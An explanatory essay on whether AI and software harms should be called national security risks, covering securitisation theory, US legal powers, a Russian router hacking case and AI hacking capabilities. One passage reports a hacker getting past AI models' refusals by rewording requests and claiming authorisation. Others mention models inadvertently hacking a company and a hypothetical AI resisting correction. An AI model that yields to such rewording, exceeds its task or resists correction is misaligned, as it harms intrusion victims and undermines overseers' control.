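# Is every harm from AI and software a national security risk? The arguments for the label and the costs of using it broadly

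## What "national security risk" means and what the label sets in motion

A national security risk usually means a danger to a state's survival, defence or essential functions. Governments once used the term mainly for armies, spies and sabotage. Since 1947, when the United States created its National Security Council, they have broadened it considerably, and they now apply it to home internet equipment, foreign-owned apps, AI models and the terms on which an AI company sells to the military. People disagree about how far the term should extend. This matters in practice because the label affects which officials handle a harm, what they may do about it, how much of their evidence the public sees and how closely courts review their actions.

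### One router flaw, three treatments

Weaknesses in the software of home routers, which connect a household's devices to the internet, show how much the choice of treatment matters. In April 2026 the US Justice Department announced that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had been exploiting known vulnerabilities since at least 2024 to steal login credentials for thousands of TP-Link routers. The intruders changed the settings on many of them so that requests to look up a web address went to Russian-controlled servers. Software picked out the requests that interested the GRU, and the servers answered those with false addresses that imitated services such as Microsoft's Outlook webmail. This let the intruders collect the targets' passwords and emails.

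If such a flaw is treated as a product defect, the maker and its customers deal with it. The maker corrects the router's built-in software, called firmware, and owners install the new version. Much of the Justice Department's own advice to owners was to update the firmware and replace any model the maker no longer supports. If the maker does nothing, a buyer or a consumer protection agency may be able to sue. They would have to show what was wrong with the product or the maker's promises about it, and the maker could see and contest that evidence. The remedy would normally apply only to that maker and that product.

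The FBI handled the intrusions as a crime. A federal court in Pennsylvania authorized it to send commands to compromised routers in the United States. The commands collected evidence of the GRU's activity, restored the proper settings and blocked the GRU's original means of access. According to the Justice Department, the FBI did not collect the content of users' communications, and owners could undo the changes with a factory reset. The court has since unsealed documents describing the operation. The department announced no charges when it announced the operation.

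Two weeks earlier, on 20 March, a federal interagency body had determined that consumer routers produced abroad "pose an unacceptable risk to the national security of the United States". Three days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, put them on its "Covered List" with immediate effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026), a law firm's note. The statute behind the list directs the FCC to add equipment once such a body has made its finding. The finding covers routers from every foreign country, including allies, and counts any major stage of development or manufacture as production. Nearly all consumer routers sold in the United States come from abroad. Listed equipment cannot receive the certification it needs, and no one may import it, market it or buy it with FCC-administered subsidies,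 according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026).

The evidence was also of a different kind. The FCC (2026) published the determination in full in its public notice and cited Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon, hacking campaigns that the US government attributes to China and that targeted American communications, energy, transport and water systems. The government did not have to prove a defect in each model it excluded or persuade a judge beforehand. A manufacturer can apply for conditional approval or go to court afterwards.

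The ban was by far the broadest of these measures, but it did nothing for the routers that the GRU had already broken into. Only the firmware updates and the FBI's commands reached those. According to an FCC news release, the ban applies to new models, so owners may keep their routers and shops may go on selling models that the commission approved earlier. The national security label alone did not give officials the powers they used. FBI officials described the router operation as a defence of national security, and the Justice Department's National Security Division helped to lead it, but they acted under a court's authorisation. The ban relied on a different power, which became available through a formal finding.

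### An ambiguous term and the questions that pin it down

Unease about the term dates back to at least the 1950s. In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, the international relations scholar Wolfers (1952) observed that American politicians were using defence arguments even about the St Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route. Supporters cited its military value in wartime, and some opponents cited its vulnerability to attack. He warned that a popular formula like "national security" may allow everyone to "label whatever policy he favors with an attractive and possibly deceptive name".

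Wolfers thought the term had meaning, and he defined security as the protection of values that a nation already holds. Objectively, security is the absence of threats to those values, and subjectively it is the absence of fear that someone will attack them. A nation's fear may not match the threat it faces. After the First World War, France asked for extra guarantees because it believed itself in exceptional danger, but other powers in the League of Nations suspected that its fear exceeded the danger.

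The term is ambiguous because nations differ over what to protect. Almost all want to keep their independence and territory. Some also want to protect foreign markets, investments or distant bases, and a base acquired to protect one thing soon becomes another thing to protect. Security also comes in degrees, and each increase means giving up something else that people value. At some point the gain is no longer worth the sacrifice. Since absolute security is unattainable, a government always has to decide how much to give up for more of it, and Wolfers held that this decision is open to moral judgment like any other.

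Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, turned this warning into seven questions. The first two, security for whom and for which values, are enough to define the concept, which Baldwin restates as "a low probability of damage to acquired values". Comparing policies also requires knowing how much security they aim at, from what threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period. A speaker need not answer all seven every time. But if the answer to "for which values?" is "all of them", national security becomes almost a synonym for national welfare, and the term no longer helps distinguish one policy goal from another.

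Advocates of a security measure find it easiest to skip the question of what it sacrifices, though scholars once asked this routinely. Baldwin (1995), in *Security Studies and the End of the Cold War*, found that scholars in the first decade after the Second World War treated security as one value among several, to be weighed against economic welfare and individual freedom. From the mid-1950s the field turned to the narrower problem of how to use nuclear weapons as instruments of policy, and gave less attention to what security was worth.

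Baldwin's questions reveal more about the router ban than the label does. The ban is meant to protect American homes, businesses and critical infrastructure from intrusion by foreign states, and it does so by restricting where routers come from. Much of the cost is likely to fall on buyers and internet providers, who have few domestic products to turn to, and any benefit will arrive slowly because older models stay in use. The hardest part to judge is how well the ban fits the threat. The FCC's notice quotes a warning about giving foreign actors "a built-in backdoor", and a ban on foreign production addresses that risk. It less clearly addresses what the GRU did, which was to exploit known vulnerabilities, because routers made in the United States can have those too.

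### Safety, security and national security

Baldwin's definition deliberately covers earthquakes as well as armies. Deterrence makes an attack less likely, while building codes reduce the damage from an earthquake without making it less likely. Both lower the probability that a state will lose something it values.

Engineers and policymakers often distinguish safety from security. Safety is protection from harm that nobody intends, such as accidents, malfunctions and most disease, while security is protection from someone who means to do harm. Holmes (2014) applies this distinction strictly in *What is National Security?*, an essay for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Holmes treats a pandemic that endangers thousands of Americans as a matter of health and domestic safety unless someone started it as an act of biological terrorism. Holmes would also ask whether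 a danger threatens the nation as a whole, whether it comes from outside, and whether the country could simply tolerate it.

There are good practical reasons for keeping safety and security apart. A manufacturer can estimate from past failures how often a router will overheat, but intruders study the defences and change their methods, so the frequency of past attacks is a much poorer guide to future ones. Publishing a safety fault usually helps people avoid it, while publishing a security hole before a fix exists may help attackers find it. But a test of intent doesn't account for the size of the harm. On Holmes's reading, even a natural epidemic that crippled the country would fall outside national security.

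Accidents and attacks are harder to tell apart in software, because an intruder can exploit a coding error that the maker introduced by accident. A security breach also need not threaten national security. A thief who empties one bank account through a hacked router has not endangered the state. In the TP-Link case, the claim of a national security risk is plausible because the GRU targeted people in the military, government and critical infrastructure.

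### How an issue becomes a security matter

Wolfers and Baldwin asked what security is, while the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, studied what people do when they call something a security matter. Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* treats the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. An official who calls an issue a security matter moves it into a special field and "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to stop the danger. Wæver calls this move securitisation, and the return of an issue to ordinary politics desecuritisation.

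The theory in its developed form breaks the process into steps:

1. A *securitising actor* presents an issue as a matter of security. This is typically someone who speaks for the state, though experts and campaigners can attempt it too.
2. The actor points to a *referent object*, the thing in need of protection. Traditionally this is the state. Where it is humanity as a whole, scholars speak of macrosecuritisation.
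3. The actor claims that the referent object faces an *existential threat*, and that there is little time. If the state falls, the argument runs, no other question on the political agenda will matter.
4. An *audience* accepts or rejects the claim. For Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, writing in 1998, an issue is not securitised until the audience accepts it. Until then there has only been an attempt.
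5. Acceptance makes room for *exceptional measures*, such as secrecy or powers that the usual rules would not allow.

The audience is the least developed part of the theory. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the research, notes that the founders never settled who counts as the audience or how to recognise its consent. There may be several audiences, and they may disagree. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win the British public's moral support but won a formal vote in Parliament, which was enough to go ahead. The router ban is even harder to fit to the theory. The formal audience was the FCC, which was legally required to act on the finding, and that is hard to describe as persuasion. Cases like this support scholars who look beyond speeches to the administrative routines and instruments through which much security policy is made without a dramatic announcement.

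A successful securitisation shows only that the relevant people accepted a claim of danger. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, it does not establish a real threat to a state's survival. George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors later found no such stockpile. Wolfers describes the opposite error, in which the American government and public were slow, in the years before the Second World War, to notice that the country was no longer within safe distance of its enemies. Calling the router ban a securitisation therefore does not debunk it, because whether foreign-made routers are dangerous depends on evidence about the routers themselves.

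Wæver worries that people in power can use the word "security" to take control of an issue. The chapter also disagrees with Baldwin about widening the concept. For Baldwin, the "whom" in "security for whom" can be a person, a state or all of humanity, provided the speaker specifies it. Wæver argues that no developed idea of security exists apart from the security of states, so calling any issue a security matter evokes threat and defence and gives the state a leading role. Careful definition would solve most of the problems with broad use if Baldwin is right, but if Wæver is right, a government can define its terms carefully and still end up treating a social problem as a kind of war.

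### Threat logic, risk logic and ordinary politics

Many security claims do not allege a threat to national survival. The phrase in the router finding, for example, was "unacceptable risk". Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) accounts for such cases by distinguishing threat logic, which concerns the direct cause of a harm, typically an adversary, from risk logic, which concerns the conditions that make a harm possible. In *Variations of riskification*, a study of climate adaptation in four European cities, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) added normal policymaking and placed all three on a scale. The table combines their account with the comparison that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted for AI, and the last row applies these distinctions to routers.

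| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | An adversary or danger will directly harm something whose survival is at stake | Certain conditions could lead to harm | The problem is governable, like many others |
| What it demands | Defence against the threat, urgently | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What it permits | Secrecy and action without the usual constraints | Precaution and safety margins against harm that is still only possible | Compromise and trade-offs |
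| Who tends to act | Political executives and security agencies | Technical experts and risk managers | Legislators, departments and interest groups |
| Typical tools | Force, emergency measures, redirected resources | Monitoring, modelling, vulnerability assessment | Ordinary legislation and budgets |
| A vulnerable router | Exclude suppliers that an enemy might control | Test devices and require prompt updates | Weigh security against price in consumer law |

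Real policies mix threat logic and risk logic. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts on AI, from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and found both logics in the government's documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the most common codes were risk (42 per cent) and regulation (20 per cent). They classed a 2024 State Department statement, which named no adversary and nothing in need of protection, as ordinary politics. A sample of 25 texts from one country can show that these patterns exist, but it is weak evidence of how common each one is. The router ban also mixes the two logics. It uses the vocabulary of risk, but its remedy, excluding a whole class of products by origin, is closer to threat logic.

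Barquet and colleagues doubt that risk logic is milder than threat logic. A threat can pass, at least in principle, but officials who see danger in everyday conditions have no obvious point at which to stop taking precautions. Specialists also tend to manage risks out of public view. In the four cities they studied, technical handling of climate risk crowded out wider social questions, and the limited urgency of this approach may have held back more ambitious plans. Both logics can therefore weaken democratic control, though under threat logic this tends to happen openly, when officials claim an exception to normal rules.

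### What the label can do in American law

In the United States the phrase "national security" has no general legal effect. Particular statutes and court doctrines attach consequences to it, each with its own conditions. The main ones are these:

- **Emergency powers.** Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy can block or regulate many transactions that involve foreign interests.
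- **Procurement and market access.** A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier's product could endanger national security systems, and it allows the government to restrict the product's use. The Defense Production Act allows the president to put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers. The FCC's Covered List reaches past government purchasing into the consumer market.
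- **Classified evidence.** Agencies can withhold classified material from the public, and in some proceedings they can show it to the judge without showing it to the other side.
- **Exemptions from public rule-making.** The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it. The requirement does not apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function.
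- **Judicial deference.** Courts give weight to the executive's judgment, usually most of all on security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court described a traditional reluctance to intrude in military and national security affairs unless Congress has provided otherwise. Litigation over TikTok and over the AI company Anthropic has tested how far that reluctance goes.

These consequences can reinforce one another. A supplier that cannot see the classified part of the case against it has less to present to a judge, who may already be inclined to accept the government's view of the danger. A public comment period would have given the supplier an earlier chance to object, but an exemption may remove that period. The FBI, by contrast, needed a court's permission before resetting the TP-Link routers.

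## The case for treating AI harms as national security matters

People who want to apply the national security label broadly tend to make three claims, often in the same speech. The first is that some AI capabilities are themselves means of attack or strategic assets, like missiles and codebreaking. The second is that many smaller harms, combined with weak rules, leave a country exposed even if no single harm would endanger it. The third is that calling a harm a national security risk gets governments to act where arguments about safety or fairness have failed. A test showing that an AI system can hack supports the first claim but has little bearing on the other two.

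### AI models as means of attack

The literal claim became much easier to defend in 2026. In April Anthropic announced an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release, because it had found that the model could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities without a person directing each step. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected technology firms and other organisations so that they could repair critical software before attackers found the same flaws.

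At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Warner was describing a test, though social media posts presented it as a real breach. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on the exercise. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos identified vulnerabilities within hours, which does not mean that it could exploit them in that time.

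Shashank Joshi, whose article in *The Economist* spread the quotation, also warned against taking it literally. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that he thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions" and regretted not adding caveats. The NSA has not disclosed what it found, so nobody outside government can check Warner's "almost all". The official's more cautious account is still enough to support the literal claim, because any hostile intelligence service would want a tool that finds weaknesses in classified networks within hours.

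The day after Warner spoke, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos that the company had released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. In a letter asking the administration to lift the order, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them said they already used other models, including freely available ones, for security audits. This weakens the case for restricting one company's product, but it also means the dangerous capability is more widespread than the attention to Mythos suggests.

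Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, gives examples of how far AI hacking capability has spread. An independent evaluation tested Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. It performed competitively on structured cybersecurity tasks against leading American models released a month or two earlier, though it was worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Uren also describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker often typed only vague instructions, and the AI identified possible weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, stressed that the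 work was authorised, and carried on.

The Addis Ababa case is good evidence that AI reduces the skill an attacker needs, but much weaker evidence of a national security risk, because police and courts ordinarily deal with people who break into companies.

Some cases involve no hostile intent. In July, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner. Under Holmes's test of intent, the hack would be a safety failure, although it was also an intrusion into another company's systems.

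### Warnings about networks and encryption

On 22 June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that they expected frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to transform both attack and defence in computer networks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. The warning is a forecast and contains no figures on attacks, but the agency heads see more intelligence about hostile hacking than almost anyone else.

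The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' advice was much less dramatic than their forecast. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) calls the danger "a core business risk" and is addressed to company boards. It recommends disconnecting systems that do not need to be online, installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported equipment, limiting who can reach critical systems and rehearsing for a breach. The agencies acknowledge that none of these steps is new. Although they usually deal with threats, here they treat the danger almost entirely as a risk to be managed. Evidently, a danger can be grave enough to alarm five countries' security agencies without requiring exceptional powers. Uren takes the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep offensive capabilities out of the wrong hands, and concludes that they should spend less effort on export bans and more on improving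 security everywhere.

Encryption supports the literal claim more strongly. It protects bank transfers and private messages as well as state secrets, and governments have treated codebreaking as a military asset for centuries. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had improved on earlier attacks in two cases. One attack substantially weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other applied to a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic described both publicly.

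The next discoveries did concern systems in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

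The government first responded publicly on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other bodies jointly said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. These messages are compatible. An adversary can copy encrypted files now and decrypt them later, and a military secret may need to stay secret for decades, so a weakness that does no harm this month can still be urgent for the NSA. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, concluded instead that the agencies could not agree.

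Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the weaknesses are. On 3 December the experts quoted in Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' statement two days later established that real weaknesses exist, but not how much easier they make an attack. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the government will not identify the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain it are staying quiet, and wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them speak. Citing a Reuters report, Soghoian adds that the NSA has already made the companies stop their AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules for future work. Soghoian considers such a halt unwise and futile, and the companies also warn in their statement that slowing legitimate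 research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Withholding the details is reasonable because publishing them could help attackers, but it also prevents independent experts from testing whether the government's restrictions match the danger.

### AI as a strategic asset

Another version of the literal claim concerns AI that does not yet exist. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, treats advanced AI much as Cold War strategists treated nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay had already described superintelligence as a national security matter, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a theory of deterrence around it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, sets out their reasoning,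 which runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent system would exceed human abilities in every strategically important domain.
2. If one great power developed such a system alone, its rivals would fear for their security and even their survival.
3. Those rivals could stop the project by force. They could launch cyberattacks on its data centres, or bomb the computing and energy infrastructure that it depends on.
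4. They would do so sooner than accept the other side's dominance, and a state that expects this has good reason not to race ahead.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy. Their strategy also includes nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which means states using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

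The argument is unusually good at answering Baldwin's questions about whose security is at stake, what threatens it and how a state might respond. But it depends on a forecast of what superintelligence could do, on rivals being able to see how close a project is to building it, and on what governments believe. If leaders in Beijing or Washington expected the other side to gain a decisive advantage, they might attack its data centres even if the expectation were wrong. Wolfers's distinction between the presence of a threat and the fear of one matters here because the fear alone could start a conflict.

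In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) promising but identify two serious problems with it. They expect it to slow AI development on both sides and so avoid many of the dangers of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across most fields. However, they doubt that it could stop progress permanently. The more immediate problem is military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Better security at AI companies, which almost everyone recommends, would therefore remove the milder options MAIM relies on.

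Even if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, their case for deterrence applies only to a small number of the most advanced AI projects. It is not a reason to treat a faulty chatbot or an intrusive phone app as a danger to the state.

### From dangerous capabilities to a vulnerable country

The aggregate claim does not follow from the literal claim and needs its own argument. A model's ability to find flaws in classified networks is irrelevant to whether biased hiring software weakens the country that tolerates it. The GRU's router campaign also showed that a country can be vulnerable to unremarkable weapons.

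That campaign also shows how small weaknesses can combine. One household's outdated router is of little interest to the state, but thousands of them let Russian intelligence search widely for valuable targets. Staff shortages can have a similar effect. *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, argues that cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency leave critical infrastructure open to adversaries and criminals who have AI tools. The agency has lost nearly a third of its staff since January 2025, though that figure doesn't show how many more attacks will succeed.

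*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes the fullest case that weak rules endanger a nation. Abiri, a law professor, argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", the article's name for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win a race for AI. This belief is right only if a lead in AI will last, regulation substantially slows innovation, and racing ahead without safeguards makes the country safer.

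Abiri disputes all three assumptions. On whether a lead lasts, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. On the burden of regulation, Abiri points to US drug approval, where median review times fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after the regulator adopted fixed timetables and clearer procedures. Abiri concedes that bad regulation can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised costs across the sector by more than $50 billion a year. Abiri tests the remaining assumption, that racing improves security, by looking at three periods taken from the 2023 Senate testimony of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

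The near-term risk, over about a year, is that small groups can use cheap AI tools to produce convincing falsehoods and hacking attempts on a scale that once required an intelligence service. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Abiri recommends labels that record where media came from, disclosure of how platforms select what people see, and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. All three depend on regulation, so a government that deregulates cannot use them.

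The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Abiri writes that some methods detect fakes with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but that figure comes from OpenAI testing its own detector on images from its own generator. A hostile intelligence service would use a different generator and would not label its images. Rules for platforms are more promising, because foreign propaganda has to pass through domestic platforms to reach its audience. The Pentagon image is a modest example of national harm, because the market recovered quickly.

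**In the medium term, one to three years,** the danger is biological. AI can give people without scientific training instructions and troubleshooting they would otherwise lack, which helps more groups make a pathogen. Abiri argues that governments need to screen orders for synthetic DNA, test models before release and strengthen export controls, and that companies competing on speed will not do enough voluntarily. Open-weight models make the problem worse because nobody can withdraw them once people have copied them.

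This is a strong argument for regulation, but it depends little on small harms adding up. A biological weapon is a means of attack, so it falls under the literal claim. Weak rules matter because they let more people obtain one.

In the long term, beyond three years, Abiri expects competition over AGI to reward governments and companies that skip safety work. A system whose goals differ from its makers' could resist correction, and once it controlled military or intelligence operations, there might be no way to recall it. Abiri also argues that a state that won the AGI race without safeguards would soon lose control of the technology, since its rivals could steal or copy the system. Abiri makes this point in reply to the view that democracies must build AGI first so that it reflects their values.

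Much of this rests on conjecture. Abiri accepts that AGI is unproven and illustrates the race partly with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how it might unfold. Abiri also argues that precautionary rules would have few drawbacks if AGI never arrived, which is hard to reconcile with the article's account of Dodd-Frank.

If AI capabilities spread between countries within months, no country can rely on a lead or contain the dangers with domestic law alone. For example, an American rule on testing models before release does not bind a Chinese company that publishes its model for anyone to download. Abiri proposes international coordination, but that requires agreement from the same governments that the article describes as locked in a race.

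The aggregate claim is therefore convincing only where someone can explain how the harms combine. For example, an adversary might exploit the same weakness in thousands of devices, or many essential services might depend on one system that fails. A thousand unfair rejections by hiring software are a serious injustice, but they don't obviously give an enemy a new way to attack or stop the state from functioning. Without such an explanation, "national security" just means "national welfare", as Baldwin warned. Even a good explanation doesn't show that security agencies should take over, since most of Abiri's remedies, such as liability, audits and disclosure, are ordinary regulation.

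### Security as a winning argument

Some people value the security label mainly for what it achieves. Abiri describes how AI companies and their political allies use it against regulation. In 2025 OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws might undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly for the same reason. Senator Ted Cruz argued that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations". The method predates the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

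Abiri argues that the method appeals to companies and politicians because it changes how lawmakers see regulation. Lawmakers can normally choose among several reasonable ways to regulate an industry, but once they equate leadership in AI with national survival, any rule that might slow a company starts to look unpatriotic. Companies gain freedom from oversight, and politicians gain a simple story to tell voters. Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, where officials call AI a strategic technology and the government dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI. The evidence for China is more circumstantial, because officials deliberate in private and the final rules kept strict controls on content.

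Supporters of tighter control use the national security label too. Warner quoted General Rudd while arguing that the government should make companies test their most advanced models before release. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, urges policymakers to adopt *Superintelligence Strategy* and calls it the "most implementable" approach to national security in the age of AI. Abiri's article also defends regulation on national security grounds, which opponents of regulation say they care about most.

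The tactic may not work as well as its users assume. Lobbying papers and speeches show what people expect to be persuasive, but survey experiments on framing can measure whether it is. The record in Congress is mixed. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation warned that America would lose the race to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the measure, but it did not become law.

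The label could succeed without being accurate, as it did with Iraq's weapons. It can also be accurate when the speaker gains from using it. OpenAI benefits commercially when lawmakers worry about China, but whether China threatens American security depends on what China does and can do.

People who use the security argument also have limited control over what it leads to. Warner wanted mandatory testing, but an executive order President Trump had signed earlier in June made federal vetting of new models voluntary. The administration's compulsory restriction that month was its order against foreign users of Anthropic's models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a leading tester of advanced AI, was among the organisations that lost access to Mythos as a result.

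## The case for keeping national security narrow

A narrow definition of national security still covers the gravest AI dangers, such as a hostile intelligence service using AI to enter classified networks. Its proponents object to how many other issues officials have put in the same category. Modern Diplomacy's *The Securitization of Everything* (2026) lists trade, technology, ports, algorithms and migration among the subjects now treated as security matters, and argues that the concept breaks down when it covers every policy. On this view, the label is worth protecting because it identifies the few dangers that should take priority over other business and may justify unusual powers.

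### From national defence to national security

*The Limits of National Security* (Donohue, 2011), a legal history, traces the phrase "national security" to James Madison's notes of the 1787 Constitutional Convention. But for a long time Americans used it rarely and loosely. It could mean unity among the states or financial stability, and a review in the Claremont Review of Books mentions a National Security Bank. Military planners spoke of "national defence", meaning war. The historian Andrew Preston counted only four public uses of "national security" by sitting presidents between 1918 and 1931, according to Defense One's *How 'National Security' Took Over America*.

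Franklin Roosevelt made the phrase "national security" common. In *Total Defense* (2025), Preston argues that Roosevelt's Democrats invented the modern idea of national security between 1937 and 1942 by extending the thinking behind social insurance to foreign policy. In his account, they reasoned that if a government could protect citizens against the risk of poverty, it could also act early against distant wars. In 1937 Roosevelt compared aggression abroad to an epidemic that needed quarantine. Over the next four years he used the phrase nearly as often as all earlier presidents combined.

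Edward Mead Earle, a historian at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, supplied much of the theory. In 1940 he told a New York audience that the word "defense" was misleading because it implied "waiting until the enemy is at one's gates". To him, security meant preventing trouble, which is a much larger task than defense because almost anything might eventually lead to trouble.

Historians disagree about whether the idea of national security broadened or narrowed in these years. *How to Tell a National Security Story* (Case, 2025) reviews Preston's book alongside one by Peter Roady, who describes the idea narrowing. In Roady's account, Roosevelt wanted security to include jobs and incomes, but business leaders campaigned against that meaning, and by the end of Harry Truman's presidency the phrase referred mainly to military responses to foreign threats. Case finds it unclear how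 much the campaign influenced Congress. Preston's account also has a gap. The New Republic's *Why America Got a Warfare State, Not a Welfare State* points out that many countries built welfare states without acquiring an ideology of national security, and that only the attack on Pearl Harbor settled the American debate about entering the war.

The National Security Act of 1947 created permanent institutions for national security, including the National Security Council and the CIA. Drezner (2024) notes in *How Everything Became National Security and National Security Became Everything*, published in Foreign Affairs, that Congress never defined the term in the act. Cold War officials then widened its geographic reach. John Foster Dulles, Dwight Eisenhower's secretary of state, held that any nation's fall to Soviet aggression made America less safe, so no country was too remote to matter. Officials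 still had one overriding danger, the Soviet Union, against which to rank the others.

Donohue divides the history into four periods and considers the latest the most troubling. It began with the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, and during it the government came to treat dangers that nobody intends, such as disease, as national security matters, and the powers of the executive branch expanded rapidly. The attacks of 11 September 2001 accelerated the trend. Philip Zelikow, who helped shape George W. Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy, said that "the frontiers of national security can be everywhere." A president uses this report to set out the threats to the country. Barack Obama's 2010 strategy tied education, health care and the federal deficit to national security.

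Trade policy shows the change. During the Depression, Congress protected American businesses with the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act, whose 283 pages never mentioned defence. In 2018, the Trump administration called steel imports from Canada, a close ally, a national security threat.

Roady's account shows that the term's meaning can narrow when organised interests want it to. Slaughter (2020) wrote that three decades of efforts to broaden the definition had "largely failed". The apparent conflict with the rest of this history arises because officials can easily add a subject to a strategy document, while budgets and institutions may take decades to follow.

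### Why the list grows and rarely shrinks

Drezner describes a ratchet in which the foreign policy establishment adds new issues to national security without removing old ones. Each addition usually looks reasonable on its own.

Several groups gain when more issues are treated as national security. Campaigners and officials want attention and money for their causes, and the Pentagon has far more money than the State Department. Describing HIV/AIDS as a security threat, for example, helped raise funds to fight it. Politicians of both parties respond to warnings that a rival is overtaking the United States in technology, first about the Soviet Union, then Japan, then China. New technology also creates new things to protect. Cobalt and lithium are now considered vital resources, along with oil and coal, and armed forces now monitor space and computer networks as well as land, sea and air.

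Removing an issue from the national security agenda is politically dangerous. In Drezner's account, voters seldom punish a government for exaggerating a threat, because officials can say that they were being cautious or that their warnings helped prevent it. But voters remember when a government played down a threat that became a crisis. Agencies also resist, since they would lose funding and staff who spent years becoming experts. Pessimism adds to the pressure, because officials who expect decline tend to see every problem as a possible tipping point. In the 1990s, by contrast, American officials expected Russia and China to become more like the United States, so they could be patient.

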